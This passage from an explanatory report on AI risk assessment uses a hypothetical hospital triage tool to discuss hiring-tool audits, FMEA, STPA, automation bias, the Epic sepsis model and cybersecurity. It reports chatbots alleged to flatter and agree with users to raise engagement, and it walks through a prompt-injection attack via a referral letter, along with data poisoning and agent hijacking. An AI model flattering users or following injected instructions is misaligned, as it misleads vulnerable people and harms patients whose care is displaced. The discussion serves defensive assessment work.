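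Enforcement did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

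The department also waited for complaints, and the local news site Hoodline (2026) reports that it received only two. That number is weak evidence of how often employers broke the law, because most rejected applicants have no way of knowing that a tool played a part. Complaints also may not have reached the department. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never got there.

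The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it has since gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division. In its November 2026 client alert, *Don't Try This in New York City*, the law firm WilmerHale predicts more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But the alert is mostly about pricing and subscriptions, so hiring audits may not be the department's first concern.

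### An audit of the whole process in Barcelona

Even a rigorous audit of a hiring tool examines only one step in hiring. By contrast, Galdón-Clavell's audit, which she describes as the first independent one of its kind, follows candidates through the whole process at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. It covers about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between September 2017 and September 2022.

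The process has seven stages. An employer sends in a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst, who turns the requirements into search terms. The analyst searches TalentClue, a commercial platform, which returns matching profiles. The analyst picks a shortlist, and the employer interviews the candidates and decides whom to hire. Bias could enter at any of these stages. For example, the platform lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and the agency keeps no record of whether they do.

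Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The result changed when Galdón-Clavell divided the vacancies by pay and working hours.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-salary (€15,000–24,000) | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| High-salary (over €24,000) | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
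| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |

There was no significant gap for the lowest-paid jobs. The gap for the best-paid jobs would pass the four-fifths rule, even though it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The agency also matched women to vacancies that paid an average of €1,147 less than those it matched to men, with a gap in the same direction in 15 of 20 sectors. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, it shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men, the widest gap of any age group.

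The records contained no one aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The agency may have failed to reach them, its searches may have excluded them, or someone may have cut them from the dataset. A test of the platform's results would not have revealed their absence, because it would have checked only how the tool treated people in the sample.

The audit cannot show what caused these gaps. The auditors had no data on candidates' skills or experience, so women in the pool for full-time jobs may have differed from the men in ways that mattered to employers. They also could not test the platform separately, because the supplier did not disclose its matching logic or any fairness results to them or to the agency. Galdón-Clavell's contrast with "model-only" audits needs some care, because an auditor with access only to the tool's outputs could have found some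 of these gaps by breaking the results down by salary. But that auditor could not have seen the analysts' choices, the missing older workers or what employers did next.

The same applies to the triage tool. It missed 120 patients in group B, and the harm to them depends on whether the nurse catches the errors. If she also finds their letters harder to follow, she will catch a smaller share of the errors than she does for group A, and the gap between the groups will widen. To check for this, the hospital has to compare how long urgent patients in each group waited for a doctor, as well as the labels they received.

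Comparisons between groups also have to be repeated over time. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, with no documented change to the software. The overall shortlisting rate also fell over that period, from about 18% to 9%. If both groups' rates had fallen in proportion, the gap would only have halved, so something else must have changed too, but the cause can't be determined from the data. Results can also get worse after testing, as Amsterdam found with a welfare fraud model that it later abandoned. Galdón-Clavell, an auditor who stands to benefit from such work, recommends continuous monitoring. For a hospital that already logs each label and waiting time, checking the miss rates of groups A and B every few months would add little cost beyond that of following up the patients it told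 to wait.

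## Assessing safety in the design

The hospital can compare groups to find out which patients are affected by the triage tool's errors. It also needs to know how a wrong label can lead to injury, and where staff or designers could prevent it. In a design-safety assessment, assessors look for harm that can happen without an attack on the system.

Some of this harm comes from faults, such as a referral letter that reaches the tool without its last page. Some comes from misuse in good faith, as when a ward manager uses the tool's labels to decide who gets a bed. The rest comes from systems that do exactly what their designers specified, but in a setting the designers did not foresee. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the US state of Washington, where a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine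 was off. Cars on the state's ferries move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars even though no part of them had failed. The cars then blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) came to hospitals in the 1990s from the aerospace and car industries. A team of people with different jobs maps a process step by step and lists the ways each step could fail, with causes and effects. The team then rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection. A high detection rating means that staff are unlikely to notice the failure in time. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a "risk priority number" and deals first with the failures that have the highest numbers.

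For the triage tool, part of the result might look like this.

| Failure (invented ratings) | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A letter arrives without its last page, which names the worst symptom | 9 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| The tool marks a sprained ankle "urgent" | 3 | 9 | 8 | 216 |
| The screen shows one patient's label beside another's name | 10 | 2 | 7 | 140 |

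The incomplete letter and the sprained ankle rank equally, although the letter could lead to a patient's death and the ankle mostly takes up other people's time. The mismatched label ranks last despite having the highest severity.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain that multiplying the ratings is unsound because they only put failures in order. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. The same change in a rating can also change the product by very different amounts. One more point of severity would add 24 to the letter's number and 72 to the ankle's.

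The car industry no longer ranks failures by multiplying their scores for severity, occurrence and detection. AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* describes a joint American and German handbook that replaces this product with tables of "action priority". The tables give the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest. Some hospitals still multiply the scores, as in *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign*, an October 2026 study of how tissue samples travel from the operating theatre to the laboratory. These hospitals should at least keep the older car-industry rule that any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 requires attention, whatever its product.

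A team can also leave failures off its list, which better arithmetic would not fix. Shebl and colleagues had two teams at English teaching hospitals analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, and compared the results with three years of incident reports. The teams had not listed the kinds of failure in nine of the 22 relevant incidents, and seven of those nine were doses that staff had failed to give. The sample is small and staff don't report every incident, but a missed dose is not an obscure failure. The triage team should check its list against the hospital's own incident reports before it rates any failures.

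FMEA also focuses on one failing step at a time, which suits a server or an infusion pump better than the triage desk. A patient at the desk can come to harm even when the tool performs within its specification and the nurse follows her instructions.

### System-theoretic process analysis

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a four-step method based on the idea that safety is a matter of control. In this view, accidents happen when the people and machines in charge of a process give it the wrong commands, often because their information about its state is wrong.

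The team begins by naming the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a condition of the whole system, such as "an urgent patient waits and no clinician checks on her". "The tool makes an error" is a poor choice of hazard because it is only one cause of that condition, and a team that starts there may overlook the others. The team then inverts the hazard to get a safety constraint, in this case that a clinician must check on every urgent patient within a set time, whatever label the tool assigns.

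Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. At the hospital, managers set the staffing and the score at which "can wait" becomes "urgent". The tool labels the patient, and the nurse accepts the label or overrules it. Leveson and Thomas point out that the diagram alone can expose a flaw. Here it might show that nobody tells the nurse what happened to the patients she left waiting, so she cannot learn from the urgent cases that she and the tool both missed.

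In the third step, the team works out how each command could be unsafe. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists four ways, and the table applies them to the nurse's decision to overrule a "can wait" label.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example (invented) |
|---|---|
| She does not give it when safety requires it | She leaves the label on a patient with sepsis |
| She gives it when it causes danger | She moves up a patient with a broken wrist, who takes the last free doctor from a patient with a stroke |
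| She gives it too early or too late | She overrules the label after an hour, once the queue has eased |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | She has a patient watched, but the watching lapses when the shift changes |

Finally, the team looks for the reasons behind each unsafe command. A false belief is a common one. In Leveson and Thomas's account of the Mars Polar Lander, the spacecraft's legs produced false signals as they unfolded. The software treated these as signs of landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground. The nurse might similarly believe that the tool has read a whole letter when it reads only the first two pages. Once the team has found that cause, the fairly obvious remedy is for the screen to show how much of the letter the tool has read.

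Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found, and more, at a lower cost. They are promoting their own method, so this deserves some caution, but it makes sense that an analysis that includes people and software would find more. STPA is a worst-case method, as *RL-STPA* (2026) observes, and does not measure frequency. The hospital could not use it to learn whether the nurse leaves a wrong label in place once a year or once a day. It would be sensible to use STPA for the desk as a whole, FMEA for the equipment behind it, and the hospital's own records to count how often errors occur.

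### What AI changes

Both methods are easier to apply to equipment with a full specification. A pump should deliver a stated dose, and any other dose is a failure. The triage tool learned from past cases, so nobody wrote down what it should do with every possible letter. Assessors can only test it on cases for which they know the right answer, and infer how it will handle the rest. *RL-STPA*, which adapts STPA to AI that learns by trial and error, similarly notes that the method's steps map clearly onto engineered parts, but that analysts have to reinterpret them for a trained network.

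AI systems also tend to fail more often on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose that 100 of the 6,000 urgent patients arrive with handwritten letters, which were rare in the training data, and that the tool misses 40 of them. If it misses 260 of the other 5,900, the overall miss rate is still 5%, but the rate for patients with handwritten letters is 40%.

Engineers often install a spare to guard against random faults, but a second copy of the tool would misread the same handwriting, and the nurse may struggle with it too. It would be safer for the tool to pass her, unsorted, any letters unlike those it has been tested on. The hospital would then have to check how reliably the tool recognises such letters.

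Performance can also drift after launch, even if the software does not change, and a test done before launch will not reveal this. Referring doctors may learn which words get a patient seen quickly and use them more often, until the words no longer distinguish the sickest patients.

### Reviewers who come to trust the tool

The hospital's main control is the nurse's review. Suppose nurses catch 80% (also an invented figure) of the tool's 300 misses a year. They correct 240 labels, and the other 60 urgent patients keep waiting. If nurses catch only 50%, 150 urgent patients keep waiting. The tool's miss rate is 5% in both cases, so a hospital that monitors only the tool would not notice the increase.

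Such a fall is quite likely. The tool gives about 51,000 "can wait" labels a year, of which 300 are wrong, so a nurse sees 169 correct labels for every mistake. Checking them carefully can start to seem like a waste of time, particularly when the waiting room is full. Researchers call this kind of over-reliance "automation bias".

A more accurate tool can leave more urgent patients waiting. If the supplier halved the misses to 150, but nurses relaxed and caught only half of those, 75 urgent patients would be left waiting instead of 60. The hospital should therefore judge an update by what happens to patients after the review, not by the tool's score.

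Once the EU AI Act's high-risk duties take effect, Article 14 will require providers to design their systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to trust the output too much. However, awareness is a weak control when the overseer is tired, such as a nurse working late into a night shift.

For a sample of patients, the hospital could have the nurse read the letter and decide before the screen shows her the label. This would keep her in practice and show how often she and the tool disagree, though it would take extra time. The hospital could also have someone recheck every waiting patient at fixed intervals. That would protect patients from mistakes by either the tool or the nurse, and would catch those who were well enough to wait when they arrived but then got worse.

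### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known clinical example is a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, an American health-records software company, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

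Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. At the alert setting the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. The alerts identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the people an extra warning could have helped.

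The researchers also calculated the chance that the model would score a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. This measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not what matters to patients.

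These figures do not apply to the current version, the second, which Epic released in 2022 and each hospital can tune on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the new version beat the old one on every measure at every site. More than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

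The later study also shows that the right alert setting varies between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied another's setting could therefore miss many more patients than it expected, or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Even at the right setting, staff would have had to investigate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours.

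The model cannot make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that hour. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The accuracy figures therefore leave out some of the sickest patients, in the hour when an emergency triage tool has to work.

A tool's accuracy is harder to measure once staff act on its output. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, so a large distortion is less likely. Their study supports the claim that the new version predicts better, but not that it saves lives, because they did not set out to measure whether fewer patients died.

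### Safe design before warnings

Medical device makers have long followed ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, whose current edition dates from 2019. Under the standard, manufacturers first try to make the design itself safe, then add protective measures such as alarms, and rely on warnings and training only for the risks that remain. Article 9 of the EU AI Act sets a similar order for high-risk systems.

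The order matters because hospitals and suppliers are tempted to reverse it. For example, a nurse may wrongly believe that the tool has read the whole letter. The supplier could remove the hazard by making the tool read every page, add a protective measure by having it refuse to label long letters, or put a warning in the manual. The warning is the cheapest option, but it works only if the nurse has read it and remembers it.

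### Hazard logs and safety cases

England's National Health Service (NHS) has two standards for the clinical safety of health software. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products. The current versions, 4.2 and 3.2 respectively, date from 2018. Under DCB0129, a manufacturer must manage clinical risks in proportion to their size, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer.

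One of these documents is the hazard log, which NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires from suppliers. The log follows each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with dates or version numbers for every update. An entry for the triage tool might start with "nurse accepts a wrong 'can wait' label". It would list the causes the STPA team found, the possible harm, the controls, the evidence that each control works, and the person who checks it. If the catch rate later dropped, the hospital would reopen the entry and add the new figure, leaving the old one visible.

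The safety case sets out the argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place, and the evidence for it. The NHS calls the document a clinical safety case report. The hospital might argue that no more than 60 urgent patients a year will go on waiting, because the tool misses 300 and nurses catch 80% of them. Laying out the argument makes its weak points easier to see. If the 80% comes from a trial on weekday mornings, it is weak evidence of how many nurses catch at night, and a reader can ask for better evidence before the tool goes live.

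A safety case requires someone to decide whether the hazards are tolerable together, whereas a log can list dozens of them without that decision. But the people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may look harder for evidence that supports their claim than for evidence against it. The hospital could ask a clinician who did not work on the project to try to refute the case.

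NHS England acknowledges that the two NHS standards do not adequately address the new risks of AI. Manufacturers, care providers and safety officers in its focus groups also said that the standards cover too little about interactions between complex systems and monitoring after launch, and that enforcement is insufficient. Health bodies need only "have regard to" the current versions. Changes to the law that took effect in 2025 and 2026 would let revised versions bind both health bodies and IT suppliers, and NHS England has consulted on the revision.

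### Chatbots that agree too much

A chatbot feature that users like may also be a hazard. A warm, patient and agreeable chatbot can help someone who wants to talk through a bad day. But if a user believes that his neighbours are poisoning him, a chatbot that keeps agreeing could strengthen the belief. A team doing a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) could easily leave out this hazard, since an agreeable answer does not look like a fault.

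Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, partly over such features. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits under their consumer protection laws. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). They also allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona claims that it sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with parents or friends (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on these claims.

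OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections in the model. It conceded that no system can be perfect and said it would keep adding safeguards, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company introduced a version for teenagers in August, and Fortune notes that all the alleged incidents may have happened before then. The states answer that the current version may be no less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the new protections do not work as intended.

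Assessors can examine the design now, whatever the courts decide. Parental controls and break reminders are protective measures around the conversation that do not change the model's agreeable manner. Changing how the model responds to a delusion goes further towards a safe design. So does changing what the developer rewards, because a model trained on users' approval or judged by the time they spend may favour answers that please them over answers that help them.

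Assessors need to test whole conversations as well as single answers, because each reply in a harmful conversation may look harmless. For example, they can have a simulated user develop a false belief over fifty messages and record whether the chatbot ever questions it. They can also simulate a lonely teenager and note whether the chatbot suggests talking to a friend or parent. The tests should include ordinary conversations too, because a chatbot that treats every sad remark as an emergency could drive away people who need someone to talk to.

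Overreaction can also come from the components around the model. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical mental health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and the language model writes a suitably therapeutic reply. His moment of stress becomes a high-priority case with a formal report. The model acted in line with the other components' output, so assessors who tested it alone would probably have found nothing wrong. They would have to send the employee's message through the whole system and see who receives the report.

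## Assessing cybersecurity, and how it differs from design safety

A cybersecurity assessment examines how someone might deliberately interfere with a system, which requires different evidence from predicting accidents. For example, a referral letter sent to a hospital that uses a triage tool could lose its last page because a scanner jams or because someone removes it. The patient waits just as long either way. Past records show how often scanners jam, but to foresee tampering, the hospital has to work out who would want to interfere with the triage tool, what they could access, and which weaknesses would help them.

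Security specialists protect three properties. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the information. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data or the system without permission. Availability means that the system works when people need it. In the hypothetical triage case, a thief who copies referral letters breaches confidentiality, someone who changes a label without permission breaches integrity, and criminals who lock the server for ransom take away availability. A changed label or a locked server endangers a patient with a stroke more than a stolen letter does.

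### A letter written for the software

The assessment centres on a threat model, which describes how someone could attack the system and what would happen as a result. For example, if the triage tool uses a language model to read letters, someone could add a sentence to a letter to try to make the model mark the patient "urgent".

The security team first lists the assets, meaning whatever is worth protecting. These include patients' records, the model and the order of the queue, which is easier to forget than the other two even though it is what the letter's author wants to change.

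Next, the team marks the trust boundaries, the points where information passes from people or machines the hospital does not control to ones it does. A letter from an outside doctor crosses one of these boundaries. Most software would only store the letter, but a language model receives it as the same kind of text as the hospital's instructions. If the letter also contains instructions, nothing guarantees that the model will follow only the hospital's instructions.

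The team then considers threats. Many teams use STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft that covers spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining more access than one should have). The sentence in the letter is a form of tampering. Its author is less likely to be a professional criminal than a doctor or relative who thinks the patient has waited too long. A clinic might even add the sentence to every letter and see this as standing up for its patients.

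A threat needs a weakness to exploit. Here the tool reads all the text in a letter, including text the nurse would not notice, and the nurse tends to trust the tool's label. The team joins these facts into an attack path in which the letter arrives, the tool marks a patient with a sore knee as urgent, the nurse accepts the label, and someone sicker waits longer.

The tool marks 9,000 of the hospital's 60,000 patients as urgent each year. Suppose one clinic refers 600 typical patients a year and its sentence always works. The tool would have marked about 90 of them urgent anyway, so the attack moves another 510 up the queue. Only three of those 510 are truly urgent. The tool would otherwise have missed them, so its misses fall from 300 to 297. A hospital that monitored only the miss rate would think the tool had improved slightly.

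MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The catalogue's description of attackers' impact includes this kind of result, in which a process looks fine although someone has altered it for their own benefit. The hospital could detect the clinic's letters by comparing the share of letters labelled "urgent" from each sender, since a clinic with 100% would stand out against an average of 15%.

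Other controls could break the path earlier. The hospital could filter out sentences addressed to software, but people can reword them to get past the filter. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, advises designers to assume that a model will eventually follow instructions it should not, and to limit what it can do and what its outputs can reach. For the triage tool, a rule outside the model could set a minimum priority from the patient's pulse and blood pressure, so that no letter could send a patient with dangerously low blood pressure to the back of the queue.

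Finally, the team tests the controls. Testers send letters about fictional patients to a copy of the system and record how many labels change and how many of the changed labels the nurses correct. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE and its partners have begun to write standard exercises of this kind, starting with attacks on organisations' chatbots.

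### Weaknesses that AI adds

Article 15 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to protect them against attacks specific to AI. The text, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, lists manipulated training data, manipulated pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

Data poisoning, the manipulation of training data, can give a model a fault that ordinary tests miss. For example, an attacker might add false past cases in which every patient from one clinic was urgent. The tool could still catch 95% of urgent patients overall, because the fault would show only in that clinic's letters. MITRE lists poisoned data among the ways attackers keep a foothold in a system. Even if the hospital changed every password, the fault would return if the supplier retrained the model on the same records. Poisoning ranks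 fifth on OWASP's 2026 list of risks to applications built on language models, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

An attacker can also change a model's input without altering the model itself. Small changes to an image or text can cause errors even though a person would notice nothing odd. With language models, the attacker can put instructions in the content, as in the triage letter. OWASP calls this prompt injection and ranks it first among risks to language model applications. Its definition includes input from legitimate users, so prompt injection can be accidental. For example, a doctor who drafts a letter with a chatbot might paste leftover instructions into it by mistake.

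Someone might steal the model, either by copying its files or by querying it enough to build an imitation from its answers. The supplier bears most of the financial loss. But a thief with a copy can practise misleading it in private, and MITRE notes that defenders find it hard to counter attacks prepared offline.

Agents increase the risk because they can act on a false instruction. According to MITRE, they commonly hold more permissions than ordinary user accounts, which makes them attractive targets. In 2026 OWASP moved "excessive agency", meaning too many functions or permissions, or too much freedom to act, from sixth place to third in its ranking. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) has a separate list for agents, which includes the misuse of tools and identities. The first entry is the hijacking of an agent's goals through malicious content, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops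 First AI Agent Risk List*.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) uses the term "cross-layer cascade" for a failure that starts in one part of a system and spreads to others, such as when a poisoned document leads the system to take an action. If the hospital had turned the triage tool into an agent that can cancel scans, a false instruction in one patient's letter could make it cancel another patient's scan.

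NIST is still developing its guidance on these weaknesses. A preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), explains that AI's weaknesses tend to depend more on context than those of other software, and are harder to predict, find and confirm. Some are inherent in the model or its training data, so a supplier may have no simple patch to offer. The comment period has closed and NIST is reviewing the responses. It has also renamed the project the *Cyber SI Profile*, where SI stands for "super intelligence". A draft taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It focuses on agents and is open for comment until 18 December, according to NIST (2026).

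### Safety and security compared

Design-safety and security assessors may study the same screen and the same nurse, but they reason differently about them.

| | Design safety | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | Accidents, misuse in good faith, and designs that do not suit their setting | People who exploit a weakness on purpose |
| What assessors protect | People, property and the environment | Information and systems, and the people who depend on them |
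| How they judge likelihood | From failure records and tests on typical cases | From attackers' skill, motive and access |
| What testing shows | How often the system fails under similar conditions | Whether particular attacks work |
| What makes the result stale | Changes to the system, its users or its setting | The same changes, plus any advance by attackers |
| Who does the work | Safety engineers, clinicians and other users | Security engineers and testers who attack the system |
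| What counts as done | A reasoned case that the remaining hazards are tolerable | Acceptable controls on every known serious attack path, with monitoring and a plan for a breach |

Article 15 makes a similar distinction, and the European Commission's *Article 15* page lists resilience to errors, inconsistencies and faults separately from measures against attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions on both. The distinction is also unclear in practice. OWASP's list of security risks includes misinformation, meaning false but credible output, which a model can produce without any attacker. A hospital should decide who will examine each item on such a list, because the security team may lack the medical knowledge to recognise a false but plausible summary.

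A security assessment can also overlook the people affected, because security teams usually begin with the organisation's assets. They may give model theft a high risk rating because the model is expensive. For an impact assessment, they also have to trace each attack path through to its effects on people, and record who could be harmed and how.

Likelihood is the hardest point to reconcile. The hospital can expect the tool's miss rate to be about the same next year if its patients and letters stay similar. It cannot estimate the likelihood of an attack this way. If 40 of 200 test letters change the label, the testers chose those 200 letters and an attacker would copy one of the 40 that worked, so the chance of a successful attack is not 20%. The hospital has to judge whether anyone has the motive and skill to find such a letter, and past records may contain no attempts.

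OWASP met the same problem when it compiled its 2026 list. Prompt injection would have fallen outside the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by recorded incidents alone, but practitioners put it first. OWASP attributes the difference to teams working hard to stop these attacks, so that fewer successful ones reach public databases. This is plausible, but practitioners may also overrate the danger, and the incident count alone cannot show which explanation is right. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) did test practitioners' views against thousands of real incidents. In its announcement, an executive at the security company Zenity says the practitioners and the incident data agreed most clearly on excessive agency.

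MITRE labels attack techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realised, which gives a rough guide to their likelihood. Assessors have good reason to give more weight to techniques that criminals have already used, but a technique that is only feasible today may be in use next year.

Safety and security test results must be interpreted differently for the same reason. A safety test on 2,000 representative urgent cases gives an estimate of the miss rate, with a margin of error. In a security test, one successful attack proves that the system is vulnerable, but a hundred failed attempts may only show that the testers lacked skill or time. If testers find no vulnerabilities, their report should therefore state who they were, how long they tried and what access they had.

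### How a security rating expires

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because its hacking ability had improved sharply. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. That June, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

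Suppose that in January 2026 the hospital's security team found a flaw in the software that receives referral letters. They rated an attack as unlikely because only a specialist with several weeks to spare could exploit the flaw. By the summer, someone with less skill might have been able to exploit it with an AI model's help. The reason for the rating would then no longer hold, even though the hospital's software had not changed.

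Megas and colleagues expect AI to affect defenders' timetables in this way, and describe attacks that are faster, larger in scale and within reach of less sophisticated attackers. In August 2026 NIST asked for public comments on modernising its national database of software flaws to account for AI-powered vulnerability research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Threat lists are also growing quickly. Cunningham and Dotter report that one phase of work on ATLAS helped add or expand more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly.

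A safety rating can also go out of date when the hospital's patients change, but staff can see that change more easily than attackers' progress, which happens elsewhere. The security team should therefore write down the assumption behind each likelihood rating, such as "needs a specialist", and name someone to check it regularly. A new flaw in a component or a marked advance in AI hacking should prompt a review before the next scheduled one.

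The same advance can help the hospital. Megas and colleagues include AI among the tools defenders can use to find flaws in source code and sort through alerts. If the supplier finds the flaw and fixes it before attackers do find it, an attack becomes less likely. The benefit depends on how quickly hospitals install the fix, and installing it quickly is harder when a change to the software may also affect patients.

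### When one team's control is the other's hazard

Security controls restrict access, but a doctor treating an unconscious patient may need a record that she doesn't normally have permission to open. Hospitals often handle this with "break-glass" access. The doctor can override the restriction in an emergency, the system logs the override, and someone reviews the reason afterwards. An attacker could also use the override, so the reviewer has to properly check the reason given.

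Limits on use can cause a similar conflict. OWASP recommends quotas on the number of requests from one source, to prevent attackers from overloading an AI system. After a train crash, the emergency department might legitimately send the triage tool several times its usual number of letters in an hour. A quota based on an ordinary day would cut the department off from the tool when the queue was longest. Megas and colleagues suggest that automated defences could lock systems down during an attack, but these could also cut the department off if they mistook the surge for an attack. Before using either control, the hospital should decide how nurses will sort patients by hand and make sure they have practised recently.

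Fast patching conflicts with the need to revalidate the tool, or check that it still works safely after a change. An unpatched flaw leaves the hospital open to attack, but a hurried patch could change which patients the tool misses. The Canadian guide exempts security patches from a new impact assessment. The exemption is reasonable for a patch to the server's operating system, but less so for a filter that changes what the model reads.

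The proposed filter for the triage letters shows why. It removes sentences that look like instructions, such as "please see this patient at once". Suppose the filter deletes such a sentence from the letters of 1% of urgent patients, or 60 people a year, and the tool then marks half of them "can wait". The tool would miss up to 30 more urgent patients a year before the nurse looks. On these invented figures, the filter could do more harm than the attack it stops, in which the clinic's letters moved 507 non-urgent patients up the queue.

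The hospital can shorten the delay by keeping a fixed set of past cases, including letters with genuine urgent requests, and running every new version on them within hours. Until the results are in, it could have a nurse read suspicious letters without the tool. It could first install the patches that do not change the model or its inputs.

### Joint analysis or separate specialists

A cyberattack can harm patients even if nobody tampers with their treatment. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that provides blood tests for several London hospitals. King's College Hospital confirmed a year later that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. Security assessors would have missed this harm if they had considered only the locked computers. Safety assessors who considered only accidental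 failures might have planned for a few hours without blood tests but not for weeks.

Joint methods start from the harm and look for both accidental and deliberate causes. *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory* (Young and Leveson, 2014) extends STPA, the control-based method of hazard analysis, to deliberate attacks. In the triage case, the team has already listed an unsafe command, where the nurse leaves a "can wait" label on a patient with sepsis. It would now ask how an attacker could cause this, as well as how it could happen by accident. Schmittner and colleagues similarly extended failure mode and effects analysis in 2014 by listing weaknesses, and the attackers who might exploit them, alongside failures.

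Such an analysis can reveal controls that work against several causes. For example, regularly rechecking waiting patients helps whether the wrong label came from a software fault, a missing page or a false instruction. A security team working alone might instead spend the same money on a better filter.

The evidence for joint safety and security methods is still limited, and consists mostly of worked examples, often by the people who developed the method. These examples show that a team can carry out a joint analysis, but not that it finds more problems or prevents more injuries than two good separate analyses.

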